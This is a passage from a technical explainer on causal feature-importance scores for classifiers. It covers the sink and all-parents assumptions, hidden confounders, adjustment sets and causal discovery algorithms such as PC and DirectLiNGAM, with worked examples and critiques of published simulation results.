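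Wrongly added features seem to be a problem for some models. In simulated car insurance data, the cost of a claim had three direct causes: damage to the car, its value, and theft. A logistic regression and a random forest both predicted the cost with 98.6% accuracy. For the regression, the six highest AMIEs all belonged to categories of damage or theft. For the forest, a severe accident had the fourth-highest AMIE, 0.17, ahead of theft, although it wasn't a direct cause. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the regression is more faithful to the mechanism behind the data. The result also shows that high accuracy doesn't ensure that a model has learned the true probabilities, which the theorem requires.

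### What hidden causes do to direct effects

A hidden common cause can give a feature a direct effect that it doesn't have, even if the label is a sink. Suppose capital and business sense are unrelated, and half of all companies have large capital and half have an owner with business sense. Sales are high in 90% of companies with both, 50% of those with one and 10% of those with neither. A company repays its loan exactly when its owner has business sense, so neither capital nor sales affects repayment. The lender has no data on business sense. Among its records, the shares of companies that repay are:

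| | Large capital | Small capital |
|---|---|---|
| High sales | 64% | 83% |
| Low sales | 17% | 36% |

A model that learned this table perfectly would have an AMIE of 0.48 for sales and −0.19 for capital. It would use sales because they indicate business sense, and capital because sales are a collider. If a company has high sales without much capital, its owner probably has business sense.

Cheng and colleagues call a feature like sales a proxy of the hidden cause and count it as a correct finding. They also count an activator, a feature that affects the label through a hidden variable, as correct. Someone who wants advice on how to change the label needs to distinguish the two, because only changing the activator will have an effect.

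However, Cheng and colleagues count capital as a false positive, and they give a test for it, which is to discard features that are independent of the label. Half of the companies with large capital repay, and so do half of those with small capital, so capital and repayment are independent as long as sales aren't held fixed. Cheng and colleagues prove that this test removes two of the three kinds of false positive possible in their setting. The third kind would arise here if sales also affected repayment. Capital would then affect repayment through sales, so the two would no longer be independent and the test would keep capital, but some or all of capital's apparent direct effect would still come from the collider. In sets of 100 random graphs with four hidden variables, they counted between 2 and 10 cases of this kind.

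When the random graphs had two to six hidden variables, the method found 84% to 99% of the true causes, proxies and activators. Cheng and colleagues attribute the decline in this share to false positives, but false positives can't lower it. Results were much worse when some direct causes of the label were hidden and had neither a proxy nor an activator among the features. With six such causes, the method found only 69% to 74% of the direct causes, and the models' accuracy fell to between 63% and 68%.

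An algorithm that allows for hidden causes can sometimes tell a proxy from a cause, and assuming that the target causes none of the other variables helps. Sani and colleagues generated 5,000 images containing bars, circles and rectangles. The label depended only on vertical bars and circles, but circles and horizontal bars made rectangles more likely. They trained a neural network on the pixels, then withheld the data on circles and ran FCI, one such algorithm, on the other shapes and the network's prediction. The only causal knowledge they gave it was that the prediction causes none of the shapes.

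FCI correctly concluded that rectangles don't affect the prediction but share a hidden cause with it. The hidden cause was the circles. With vertical bars held fixed, horizontal bars are unrelated to the prediction, but they become related to it when rectangles are also held fixed. Rectangles must therefore be a collider, so they don't cause the prediction. The sink assumption rules out the prediction causing rectangles, which leaves only a hidden common cause. The AMIE for rectangles would have been nonzero and would not have revealed that their relationship to the prediction came from a hidden common cause.

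### A chain or a fork

Even with no hidden causes, the sink assumption often leaves total effects undetermined. Take 1,000 companies with capital X and sales Z distributed as in the running example, so that 80% of those with large capital and 20% of the others have high sales. Suppose now that the classifier gives a high rating to 80% of companies with high sales and 20% of those with low sales, regardless of capital.

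If capital pays for growth in sales, the graph is the chain X → Z → O. Setting capital to large makes sales high in 80% of companies, and setting it to small makes them high in 20%. Therefore

P(o | do(X=1)) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

P(o | do(X=0)) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32,

and the contrast for capital is 0.36. If instead companies with high sales put their profits into capital, the graph is the fork X ← Z → O. Changing capital then changes nothing else, and its contrast is 0.

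| | Chain | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of sales | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Total effect of sales | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Direct effect of capital | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect of capital | 0.36 | 0 |

Both graphs satisfy the sink assumption and fit the records exactly. The only independence in the data is that capital and the rating are independent given sales, and both graphs imply it. A company therefore cannot determine from the data and the assumption whether raising capital would improve its rating. If capital and sales may also share a hidden cause, the contrast could be anything from −0.12 to 0.48.

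Li and colleagues point out that without a unique graph an analyst can't estimate average treatment effects or counterfactuals, and they chose direct effects partly for that reason. But their score for capital is 0 under both graphs, so it would miss capital's whole effect if the chain is the correct graph.

The time order of the features can decide such cases. If the capital figure dates from January and the sales figure covers the rest of the year, sales can't have caused capital, so only the chain remains. Statisticians call this tiered background knowledge. They divide the variables into tiers and forbid arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. The sink assumption is the simplest version, with all features in the first tier and the target alone in the second.

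Adding tiers can determine the direction of many more arrows. In an example from *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023), the data alone determine two of seven arrows, and the data together with a time order determine six. Some of the six lie within a single tier, because an arrow from an earlier tier can determine the direction of the arrow that follows it. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) has a similar example with data on children's screen time, sleep and well-being, where the time order determines two arrows directly and two more follow from those. The sink assumption alone does not determine further arrows in this way, because direction spreads along arrows that leave a variable, and no arrow leaves a sink.

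*Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) notes that sorting variables into tiers by time doesn't affect which variables are neighbors. Tiers also don't rule out hidden common causes, but *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) extends their use to data that may contain such causes.

### Breakfast before a diabetes test

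When the label isn't a sink, a direct effect read off a good model can be entirely spurious. In an example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose G to find out whether they have diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose depends on the disease and on the C grams of carbohydrates in the breakfast:

G := 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise.

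The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Whether a patient has diabetes is independent of what they eat for breakfast.

Now consider the best possible predictor of diabetes from G and C. Among patients who ate C grams, glucose is normally distributed around 85 + 0.4C for the healthy and around 125 + 0.4C for those with diabetes. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

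[(G − 85 − 0.4C)² − (G − 125 − 0.4C)²] / 200 = 0.4·(G − 0.4C − 105).

Adding the log-odds of diabetes before the test, ln(0.15/0.85) = −1.73, gives

log-odds = 0.4·(G − 0.4C − 109.3).

So at a fixed glucose level, each gram of carbohydrates lowers the log-odds by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A patient with a reading of 120 has a 93% chance of diabetes after a breakfast with 10 grams of carbohydrates, but only a 0.5% chance after one with 60 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading.

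But if a patient actually eats another gram, glucose rises by 0.4, which raises the log-odds by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The two changes cancel, so the total effect of carbohydrates on the log-odds is zero.

Both figures are correct for the prediction, which causes none of the other variables. An analyst who wrongly assumed the same of the disease would read the nonzero direct effect as proof that carbohydrates act on the disease, and would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Conventional Shapley values also give carbohydrates a negative association with the disease in this example, and Martin and Haufe propose a causal variant that gives them no such association.

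In this case, carbohydrates are independent of diabetes but become dependent on it when glucose is fixed. If the data are faithful and there are no hidden causes, only the graph C → G ← Y fits, which contradicts the sink assumption. The independence test from Cheng and colleagues would discard carbohydrates but keep glucose as a supposed cause of diabetes. A hidden cause could produce the same pattern, as it did with capital and business sense, so the pattern shows that at least one assumption is wrong but not which one.

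### Judging the assumption in practice

Usually the best evidence for the assumption is that the features took their values before the label did, as with income on a loan application and later repayment. But the order of events can differ from the order in which they were recorded. For example, a doctor records a patient's glucose before diagnosing diabetes, but the disease was there before the test and raised the reading.

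When records have no time order, the arrows an algorithm infers are a poor substitute for it. Loranchet and Assaad searched for the causes of diabetes in French health data on 101 administrative departments in 2023. Their algorithm and a standard one both picked chronic kidney disease and vascular disease as causes. These are common complications of diabetes, so the arrows probably point the wrong way. Loranchet and Assaad warn that such data can't establish causes. An analyst who had assumed that diabetes causes none of the other variables would have got the same two arrows and could not have used the data to correct them.

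Some data sets contain variables that arise only after the outcome, such as the number of reminder letters a lender sent to a borrower. These often predict the label very well, and Cheng and colleagues require analysts to remove them. Removing all of them doesn't confound the remaining features by hiding a common cause, because anything these variables cause is also a consequence of the label and is removed too. But removal works only for questions about the label, because an explanation of a classifier's predictions has to include any of these variables that the classifier uses.

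The assumption is harder to handle when the target affects later values of the other variables. For example, a bank may lend more to a company with a high rating, which changes the company's liabilities, and these are then used in its next rating. Using separate variables for each year keeps the graph free of cycles, and this year's rating then causes none of the variables recorded so far.

But last year's rating now belongs in the graph. It affects this year's liabilities, and it may also affect this year's rating directly if the bank's staff are reluctant to change their earlier judgment. In that case, if an analyst has no data on last year's rating, it is a hidden common cause of a feature (liabilities) and the label (this year's rating), and the estimated direct effect of liabilities would partly reflect the staff's reluctance.

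## Assuming that every feature is a direct cause of the target

The sink assumption does not specify which features affect the target. Under the all-parents assumption, every feature has an arrow directly into the target, so only the arrows among the features remain to be found. For the five features in the Shiga Bank data, this reduces the number of possible graphs from 936,992 under the sink assumption to 29,281.

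The all-parents assumption implies the sink assumption, because an arrow from the target back to a feature would create a cycle. Takahashi and colleagues can therefore run causal discovery on the features alone. Leaving out the target is safe if it is a sink, since a variable without effects can't be a common cause of two others. They made the all-parents assumption for the bank data, although they label it there with the letter they use elsewhere for the sink assumption.

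Taken literally, the all-parents assumption is often false. But if the target is a sink, drawing arrows that don't exist does surprisingly little harm.

### Direct causes can still affect one another

The all-parents assumption doesn't determine the score, because it allows features to affect one another. In the running example of 1,000 rated companies, the assumption holds under all three graphs, since capital and sales both have arrows into the rating. Yet the contrast for capital is 0.44 if capital raises sales and 0.20 otherwise.

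A stronger assumption does make total and direct effects equal. *Finding Valid Adjustments under Non-ignorability with Minimal DAG Knowledge* (2021) assumes that the treatment directly affects only the outcome and that the outcome affects nothing, so the treatment has no indirect route to the outcome. If this were true of every feature, no feature would influence another. Without hidden common causes, the features would also be independent of one another, and the raw share P(o | x) would be correct for all of them. But capital and sales are strongly correlated in the running example, so the assumption can't hold for every feature there unless something hidden affects both.

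The difference between total and direct effects matters when choosing which variables to adjust for. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015), the manual for a program that finds adjustment sets, lists separate sets for each. An analyst who holds all other features fixed because "every feature is a direct cause" gets the direct effect.

### Why extra arrows into a sink are harmless

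Suppose the target is a sink and there are no hidden common causes. We add an arrow to the true graph from each feature that lacks one into the target.

1. The target has no outgoing arrows, so the additions can't create a cycle.
2. Every added arrow ends at the target, so each feature X keeps exactly the parents it had.
3. The target isn't a parent of X, so those parents satisfy the backdoor criterion in the true graph.
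4. With p for the values of the parents, both graphs therefore give the same correct formula:

P(o | do(x)) = Σ_p P(o | x, p) · P(p).

The right side depends only on the records and the parents of X, so the extra arrows can't change it. Under monotonicity, the arrows can't change Nec or Suf either, because their formulas use the same group rates with different weights.

In the fork example from the previous section, sales drive capital, and the share of high ratings is 80% with high sales and 20% with low sales. Now add the false arrow from capital to the rating. The parent of capital is still sales, so

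P(o | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5,

and P(o | do(X=0)) is the same sum. Capital scores 0, as it should. The graph allows capital to have an effect, but the data show none.

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, prove that any valid adjustment set in a graph with extra arrows, not just the set of parents, is also valid in the true graph. This is because removing an arrow can't open a blocked path or turn a variable into a descendant of X. Their theorem covers extra arrows anywhere, provided the graph stays acyclic. Even if no variable affects any other, an analyst who draws an arrow between every pair still gets every effect right, given enough data.

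But an adjustment set that is valid in the true graph may fail in the larger one. Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024) explain in *Adjustment Identification Distance* that extra arrows can reduce the number of correct formulas an analyst can derive, but never to zero if the graph is fully directed and has no hidden variables. For example, if industry affects the rating only through capital, the analyst can estimate capital's effect on the rating without adjusting for industry. With an extra arrow from industry to the rating, the analyst has to adjust for industry, which gives the same answer but takes more data.

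This drawback can become large if software picks the adjustment set. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (Hu and van der Pas, 2025) describes an "optimal" set, the valid set that gives the lowest variance in large samples. It consists of the parents of the target and of any variables on the causal paths from X to the target, minus X and anything those variables affect. Under the all-parents assumption, that means every feature except X and its descendants. With seven features in ten bins each, if X affects none of the other features, the optimal set contains all six of them, which gives 1 million groups to average over. Takahashi and colleagues' simulations have only 5,000 records. Adjusting for the parents of X is usually less efficient in theory, but the false arrows can't add variables to that set.

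### Partly known graphs and hidden causes

Both conditions of the proof matter, because an extra arrow can make a solvable problem look unsolvable when capital and sales share a hidden cause and capital also raises sales. Suppose sales don't affect the rating. The path capital ← hidden cause → sales then doesn't reach the rating, and capital needs no adjustment. Adding an arrow from sales to the rating completes a path from capital to the rating through the hidden cause. Only sales could block this path, but sales are a descendant of capital, so no set satisfies the backdoor criterion and we lose the correct formula without getting a wrong one.

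Henckel and colleagues point out a similar problem for graphs in which some edges have no direction. In the 80%/20% example, the data can't show whether capital affects sales or the reverse. If only sales have an arrow into the rating, the graph determines the effect of sales. If capital has one too, the graph alone doesn't determine that effect, because sales might also act through capital. The analyst can still estimate the effect under each direction. In these records, adjusting for capital (if capital affects sales) and the raw comparison (if sales affect capital) both give 0.60.

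The all-parents assumption is safe only if the target is a sink, meaning that it causes none of the features. If the target does cause a feature, the assumption reverses an arrow, which is a different mistake from adding a superfluous one. For example, if a disease causes a symptom, the assumption makes the symptom a cause of the disease instead. The symptom then has no parents in the assumed graph, so the analyst uses the raw contrast and reports 0.71 for its effect on the disease, when the correct value is 0.

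Wrong arrow directions among the features can be just as damaging. In a five-variable example from Peters and Bühlmann, adding one false arrow leaves all 20 effects of one variable on another correct, while reversing one true arrow makes eight of them wrong for many data distributions. Hu and van der Pas say that graph-learning algorithms more often get an edge's direction wrong than miss the edge. The all-parents assumption therefore removes the need to find the arrows from features to the target, where a false arrow would do little harm, but the algorithm must still find the directions among the features, where mistakes are riskier.

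### What a missing arrow can do

"Missing arrows represent the assumptions," says the sociologist Felix Elwert in his course slides on causal graphs. An arrow allows an effect of any size, including zero, whereas a missing arrow asserts that there is no direct effect. Here are the two kinds of mistake in small graphs:

| True graph | Mistake | True score for capital | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
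| capital ← sales → rating | adds capital → rating | 0 | 0 |
| capital ← sales → rating, capital → rating | omits sales → rating | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| capital → sales → rating | omits sales → rating | 0.36 | 0 |

In the second row, the omission leaves the graph without the backdoor path from capital through sales to the rating. An analyst looking for the smallest valid adjustment set concludes that no adjustment is needed and reports the raw contrast. In the third row, the omission removes capital's only causal path to the rating from the graph, so an analyst who trusts the graph reports 0 without looking at the data.

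The harm from omitting an arrow depends on how the analyst uses the graph. An analyst who always adjusts for the parents of X, and never sets a score to zero because of the graph, gets 0.20 in the second row and 0.36 in the third, because adding or omitting arrows into the target doesn't change any feature's parents. But the same analyst would report 0.44 in the second row if the graph omitted the arrow from sales to capital.

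One advantage of missing arrows is that data can sometimes contradict them. In the third row, the incomplete graph implies that sales and the rating are unrelated, but the records clearly show that they are related. The all-parents assumption never implies that a feature and the target are unrelated, so data can't contradict it in this way. If an arrow means "may affect," the assumption holds for any target that is a sink.

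### Zeros have to come from the data

Under the all-parents assumption, every feature has a causal path to the target, so we can no longer use the graph to set any score to zero. Takahashi and colleagues note that we can't identify features that are independent of the target under this assumption. The graph no longer shows which features these are, but with correct adjustment their estimated scores still approach zero as the sample grows.

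With limited data, the estimates won't be exactly zero. In the fork example, which has 1,000 companies, the standard error for capital is about 0.03, so a contrast of 0.02 or 0.03 in either direction could easily be due to chance.

Taking the maximum over value pairs makes this worse. Suppose a feature has ten unordered values and is unrelated to everything else, including the decision. There are 5,000 records, 500 for each value, and half of all decisions are positive. The share of positive decisions at each value then has a standard error of about 0.022. For a single pair of values chosen in advance, the estimated shares differ by 0.025 on average. But the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten shares averages about 0.07, and that gap is the feature's global score. With as many records as the Shiga Bank data it would still be about 0.04. (For a feature with ordered values the bias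 is somewhat smaller, because only increases count.)

Galhotra and colleagues found in simulations that the variance of their estimates shrinks with more records. Peters and Bühlmann caution that whether superfluous variables stop mattering in a finite sample depends on the regression method. An analyst can measure the noise by shuffling X among cases with the same values of the adjustment set and recomputing the maximum. If the recomputed maximum is regularly 0.07, a reported score of 0.06 is no evidence that the feature matters.

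More data won't help if the program falls back on P(o | x), as Takahashi and colleagues do when they find no adjustment set. In the fork example, if the program finds no adjustment set because a discovery algorithm can't determine the direction of the arrow between capital and sales, capital keeps its spurious score of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, however many companies are in the bank's data. Frequent use of this fallback might explain why some of their simulation results under the all-parents assumption are almost identical to those without a graph.

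They conclude that, because of the fallback, estimates under this assumption should be at least as good as those without a graph. This isn't guaranteed, because the fallback covers the case where there is no adjustment set but not the case where the set is wrong. If capital really does raise sales, the raw contrast of 0.36 is correct, but an algorithm that gets the arrow backwards would make the analyst adjust for sales and report 0.

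### Choosing between the two assumptions

| | Sink assumption | All-parents assumption |
|---|---|---|
| What it asserts | The target causes none of the features | Every feature has an arrow into the target, so the target is also a sink |
| What it leaves to be learned | Arrows among the features, and which features have arrows into the target | Arrows among the features |
| Where zero scores come from | The graph or the data | Only the data |
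| Scores it can get wrong even if the target is a sink | Real effects, if the search misses an arrow into the target | Irrelevant features, which get small positive scores from noise |

Under either assumption, a wrong arrow among the features can make a score badly wrong, and so can a target that isn't a sink.

The choice of assumption therefore depends first on whether the target is a sink. If it isn't, neither assumption is suitable. If it is, the all-parents assumption is the better default for estimating the size of effects, because searching for arrows into the target can only lose real effects or confirm arrows that would have been harmless to assume. The sink assumption alone is better when the analyst wants to know which features matter at all, or has so few records that noise would hide the smaller scores. The analyst then needs some reason to trust the algorithm's decisions to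 leave arrows out.

The all-parents assumption is especially convenient when the order of the features is known. Henckel and colleagues show that any set containing all parents of X and none of its descendants is a valid adjustment set, as long as it excludes the target. If a bank knows that industry comes before capital and capital before sales, it can adjust each feature for all the earlier ones without knowing which of them affect it. This requires that there are no hidden causes and that there are enough records to fill the groups.

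It is essential to adjust only for earlier features. Hu and van der Pas describe a rule by VanderWeele and Shpitser to adjust for every variable that causes the treatment, the outcome or both. Under the all-parents assumption, every feature causes the outcome, so an analyst who applied the rule to all of them would also adjust for features that X affects. If capital raises sales, the analyst would again estimate the direct effect of 0.20 instead of the total effect of 0.44.

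When it's feasible to search for arrows into the target, it's worth computing the scores both with the arrows found and under the assumption that every feature is a parent. Suppose the search finds no path from a feature to the target, which makes its score zero, but its score under the all-parents assumption is well above the noise level from shuffling. Then either the search missed an arrow or the adjustment left some confounding, and the analyst shouldn't report the zero until they know which.

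## Learning the remaining arrows from data

The sink and all-parents assumptions don't specify the arrows among the features, and the scores depend on those arrows. In the running example of 1,000 rated companies, capital's score is 0.44 if capital raises sales and 0.20 if sales raise capital. An analyst who doesn't know the arrow's direction can run a causal discovery algorithm, which estimates the arrows from the records.

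Such an algorithm infers causation from some trace it leaves in the data. The PC algorithm, invented by Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses which variables are independent of which, while DirectLiNGAM, which Shimizu and others published in 2011, uses the noise. Takahashi and colleagues combined these and four other algorithms with their two assumptions, and measured on simulated data how close the resulting scores were to the true ones.

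### How to enter prior knowledge

Analysts can enter what they know as a matrix with a row and a column for each variable. In lingamr, an R package for DirectLiNGAM, the row stands for the effect and the column for the cause. An entry of 1 means that the arrow exists, 0 that it doesn't, and −1 that the algorithm has to find out. For capital, sales and a rating that causes neither of them, the matrix is:

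| Effect (row), cause (column) | Capital | Sales | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | | −1 | 0 |
| Sales | −1 | | 0 |
| Rating | −1 | −1 | |

The zeros in the last column encode the sink assumption. To add the all-parents assumption, the analyst either changes both entries in the last row to 1 or runs the algorithm on the features alone and then draws an arrow from each feature to the target. A row of zeros means that nothing else in the data causes the variable, which is a reasonable assumption for a company's industry.

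People often know something vaguer, for example that more capital eventually improves a rating, without knowing by what route. *On the Representation of Pairwise Causal Background Knowledge* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies how to combine such statements with a graph learned from data. An analyst who knows that X does not cause Y, even indirectly, can always translate this into the directions of single arrows. The sink assumption consists entirely of negative statements like this, so it is easy to include.

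Knowing that X does cause Y by some route can be harder to express. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, X can reach Y only through A or B. Knowing that X causes Y then establishes the arrows from A and B to Y. It also implies that X directly causes at least one of A and B, which no choice of single arrows can represent.

### PC: arrows from independences

PC assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes, and works in four steps:

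1. Draw a line between every two variables.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, either outright or with some other variables held fixed.
3. Look for colliders. Suppose A and B each have a line to C but not to each other. If A and B became independent without C being fixed, C is a collider, so draw A → C ← B.
4. Give a remaining line a direction if the opposite direction would create a cycle or a collider that step 3 would have found.

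Suppose a company's capital and its location both affect sales, and only sales affect the rating. PC starts with six lines, one between each pair of variables. Capital and location are unrelated, so it removes the line between them. With sales held fixed, neither is related to the rating, so it also removes the lines connecting them to the rating. The three remaining lines connect sales to each of the other variables.

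Capital and location were independent when sales weren't held fixed, so sales are a collider with arrows from both. If the rating also had an arrow into sales, capital and the rating would also have been independent when sales weren't held fixed. They weren't, so the last arrow runs from sales to the rating, and PC has found the whole graph.

But without data on location, PC finds only the undirected path capital – sales – rating, with no collider. Three graphs fit this path: capital → sales → rating, its reverse, and a fork with sales in the middle. They form an equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independences, so more records would not help PC distinguish between them. The sink assumption excludes the reversed chain, leaving the first chain and the fork. These are the two graphs from the earlier example where capital scored either 0.36 or 0.

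In the table of 1,000 rated companies, every pair of variables stays dependent with or without conditioning on the third, so the PC algorithm can't remove any edges. All six acyclic graphs that connect every pair among capital, sales and the rating fit the data. Assuming that the rating has no outgoing arrows leaves two graphs, which differ only in the direction of the arrow between capital and sales.

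### DirectLiNGAM: arrows from noise

DirectLiNGAM can often choose between graphs that PC cannot, but it requires linear equations and noise that is not Gaussian (normally distributed). Like PC, it assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Tetrad's *DirectLiNGAM*, part of the manual for a causal discovery program, outlines the procedure:

1. For each variable, regress the others on it and test whether the residuals, the parts that the regression doesn't explain, are independent of it. The variable that passes best goes first in the causal order, because nothing else in the data causes it.
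2. Remove this variable's influence from the others and repeat until every variable has a place.
3. Regress each variable on the ones before it, and draw an arrow wherever the coefficient is clearly different from zero.

To see why the residuals reveal the direction, suppose capital is either 1 or −1 (above or below average), luck is independently 1 or −1, and sales are capital plus luck. Regressing sales on capital gives a slope of 1 and leaves luck as the residual, which is independent of capital. Regressing capital on sales gives a slope of 1/2:

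| Capital | Luck | Sales | Capital − sales/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The residual in the last column is always 0 when sales are 2 or −2, and never 0 when sales are 0. It is therefore not independent of sales, even though the two are uncorrelated, so capital comes first in the causal order.

This test fails when the variables are jointly Gaussian. Regression residuals are always uncorrelated with the regressor, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. Both directions therefore pass the test, and the algorithm chooses between them by chance.

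The sink assumption is easy to add to the first step. In gCastle's *Source code for castle.algorithms.lingam.direct_lingam*, the algorithm excludes declared sinks from the candidates for the next place in the order. In an example from the Python package LiNGAM, three of the six variables are declared sinks, and those three come last in the order.

Takahashi and colleagues also used:

- RESIT, which applies the same idea to nonlinear equations with additive noise, by testing the residuals of nonlinear regressions.
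- LiM, which extends the linear method to data with both continuous and discrete variables.
- NOTEARS, which expresses the ban on cycles as a smooth equation, so that a standard numerical optimizer can search for the graph. It assumes that all noise terms have the same variance. A version called NOTEARS-MLP uses neural networks for nonlinear equations.

In their experiments, all six algorithms could use the all-parents assumption, but only PC and DirectLiNGAM could use the sink assumption. RESIT can now use it too, and LiNGAM's *How to use prior knowledge in RESIT* shows an example with two declared sinks.

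### An experiment with eight variables

Takahashi and colleagues simulated data from a graph with seven features and a target. As in their simulation with five small graphs, they used 5,000 records per run, ten equal-width bins and CatBoost, and ran each setting 100 times. The equations were linear or nonlinear, and the noise was uniform or Gaussian. They estimated each feature's global score (its largest Nesuf) for the classifier's predictions.

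They report two measures. The error is the average absolute difference between the true and estimated global scores. Spearman's rank correlation measures whether the features come out in the right order of importance:

1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's true and estimated rank. It is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse. With seven features, swapping two neighbors in the order lowers it from 1 to 0.96.

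These are the errors. The NOTEARS rows refer to NOTEARS-MLP in the nonlinear columns.

| Method and assumption | Linear, uniform | Linear, Gaussian | Nonlinear, uniform | Nonlinear, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 0.1709 | 0.1912 | 0.0337 | 0.0372 |
| DirectLiNGAM, none | 0.0032 | 0.3605 | | |
| DirectLiNGAM, sink | 0.0032 | 0.2846 | | |
| DirectLiNGAM, all-parents | 0.1700 | 0.1910 | | |
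| PC, none | 0.0633 to 0.0953 | 0.0981 to 0.1186 | 0.0398 | 0.0323 to 0.0325 |
| PC, sink | 0.0092 to 0.0703 | 0.0088 to 0.1013 | 0.0183 | 0.0325 |
| PC, all-parents | 0.1709 | 0.1912 | 0.0337 | 0.0372 |
| NOTEARS, none | 0.1708 | 0.4162 | 0.0521 | 0.0575 |
| NOTEARS, all-parents | 0.1708 | 0.1913 | 0.0337 | 0.0382 |
| RESIT, none | | | 0.0250 | 0.0292 |
| RESIT, all-parents | | | 0.0334 | 0.0377 |

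With linear equations and uniform noise, DirectLiNGAM has an error of 0.0032 and a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.1709 and 0.61 without a graph. Adding the sink assumption does not change either figure, probably because the algorithm already put the target last.

With Gaussian noise, DirectLiNGAM without prior knowledge does much worse than using no graph. Its error is 0.3605, compared with 0.1912 without a graph, and its rank correlation is 0.33, compared with 0.555. If the target happens to come early in the causal order, every feature after it scores 0. The sink assumption prevents this. It raises the rank correlation to 0.74, which is better than without a graph, but only lowers the error to 0.2846, which is still worse. NOTEARS without prior knowledge has an even larger error of 0.4162.

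PC does about equally well with either kind of noise, as expected, since it uses only independences. With the sink assumption and Gaussian noise, its error is as low as 0.0088, but this is a best case that a bank could not count on. When PC left lines undirected, Takahashi and colleagues tried the possible directions and reported the graphs with the highest and lowest rank correlation, which they could identify only because they knew the true scores. The graph with the lowest correlation had an error of 0.1013, which is still only about half the error without a graph.

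The sink assumption seems to prevent some of PC's errors as well as narrow down the possible graphs. With uniform noise, PC's best graph had a rank correlation of 0.90 without prior knowledge and 0.98 under the sink assumption. If PC without prior knowledge had always found the right equivalence class, its best graph would have been at least as good as the best one under the assumption, so it must sometimes have drawn wrong arrows.

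In the mixed data, two of the features had binary noise and all equations were linear. When the rest of the noise was uniform, LiM's error was 0.1234 without prior knowledge and 0.1380 under the all-parents assumption, compared with 0.1741 without a graph. When the rest was Gaussian, the error without a graph was 0.1546. LiM's error was higher than that without prior knowledge (0.1726) and slightly lower under the all-parents assumption (0.1540).

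In the nonlinear settings, the errors were small even without a graph, so there was less to gain. With uniform noise, PC with the sink assumption cut the error from 0.0337 to 0.0183. With Gaussian noise, no method ranked the features correctly, and the highest rank correlation was 0.39. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that monotonicity may fail there. PC may also have done badly because the test they used, Fisher's z, detects only linear association. X and X² have a correlation of 0.97 if X is uniform between 0 and 1, but 0 if X is Gaussian with mean zero, so PC could remove a real arrow in the Gaussian case.

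### Where the conclusions and the tables disagree

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that, in all linear cases, they could estimate the scores and their order better than without a graph. This is true if it means that at least one algorithm did better in each linear setting. But an analyst has to choose an algorithm without knowing the true scores, and DirectLiNGAM, NOTEARS and LiM each had larger errors than using no graph in at least one of these settings.

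They also write that PC and NOTEARS were consistently accurate in the linear settings, but in the table, NOTEARS matched the no-graph result with uniform noise and had the largest error of all with Gaussian noise. They say that NOTEARS-MLP with prior knowledge performed best in the nonlinear Gaussian setting. It had the highest rank correlation, but its error of 0.0382 was slightly above the 0.0372 without a graph. RESIT without prior knowledge had the lowest error, 0.0292.

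Their claim that the all-parents assumption does at least as well as no graph is nearly right, but only because the two perform almost the same. With the assumption, RESIT, NOTEARS and NOTEARS-MLP each did slightly worse than with no graph in one of the Gaussian settings, though these differences are well within the variation between runs. The assumption helped surprisingly little, except with LiM on mixed data with uniform noise.

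The error was 0.1700, but it should have been close to 0.0032, plus some noise for irrelevant features. DirectLiNGAM recovered the scores almost perfectly from linear data with uniform noise, so it should also have found the arrows among the features when it searched them alone. Any extra arrows into a sink should have been harmless because, as the previous section showed, they don't matter when the analyst adjusts for a feature's parents.

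The most likely explanation, though it is a conjecture, is that the program usually didn't adjust and fell back on P(o | x). Under the all-parents assumption, PC's best and worst graphs have the same error as no graph to four decimal places in all four settings. If the program had adjusted for anything, reversing arrows among the features would have changed some of the scores. It could have failed to adjust because the search for adjustment sets failed, or because it received a graph with the arrows into the target but without those among the features. The LiM result suggests that it did adjust in some cases.

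Binning may have contributed, because it leaves some of the confounding in place. Equal-width bins also leave few records at the extremes. If 5,000 Gaussian values are split into ten equal-width bins, the lowest and highest bins typically hold fewer than ten values each, and a global score often compares those two bins.

LiNGAM's tutorial *Causal Explanations with LEWIS* shows how unreliable scores become with few records. It uses known equations and computes the scores from 400 test cases, with five bins per feature. One feature slightly lowers the label in the equations, yet its largest Nesuf, 0.26, is for raising the feature from its lowest bin to the second lowest. Empty cells, or combinations of values with no records, are another possible cause of this mismatch if the software adjusts for more variables than the feature's parents.

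But neither binning nor empty cells would make the errors match the no-graph errors so exactly. They would also affect the scores under the sink assumption, where errors were sometimes tiny. An error of 0.0032 is hard to achieve with ten bins and 5,000 records unless the "true" scores came from the same records and formula, with only the graph corrected. In that case, problems with binning would largely cancel out whenever the algorithm found the right graph.

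To locate the fault, one could compute the scores on the true graph after adding the missing arrows into the target. If the error is still about 0.17, the problem is in the calculation, not in the all-parents assumption or the discovery algorithm.

### Reporting a range when several graphs fit

When an algorithm finds only an equivalence class, the analyst can compute the score under every graph that fits both the data and the prior knowledge, and report all the results. For the 1,000 rated companies, assuming no hidden common causes, these are:

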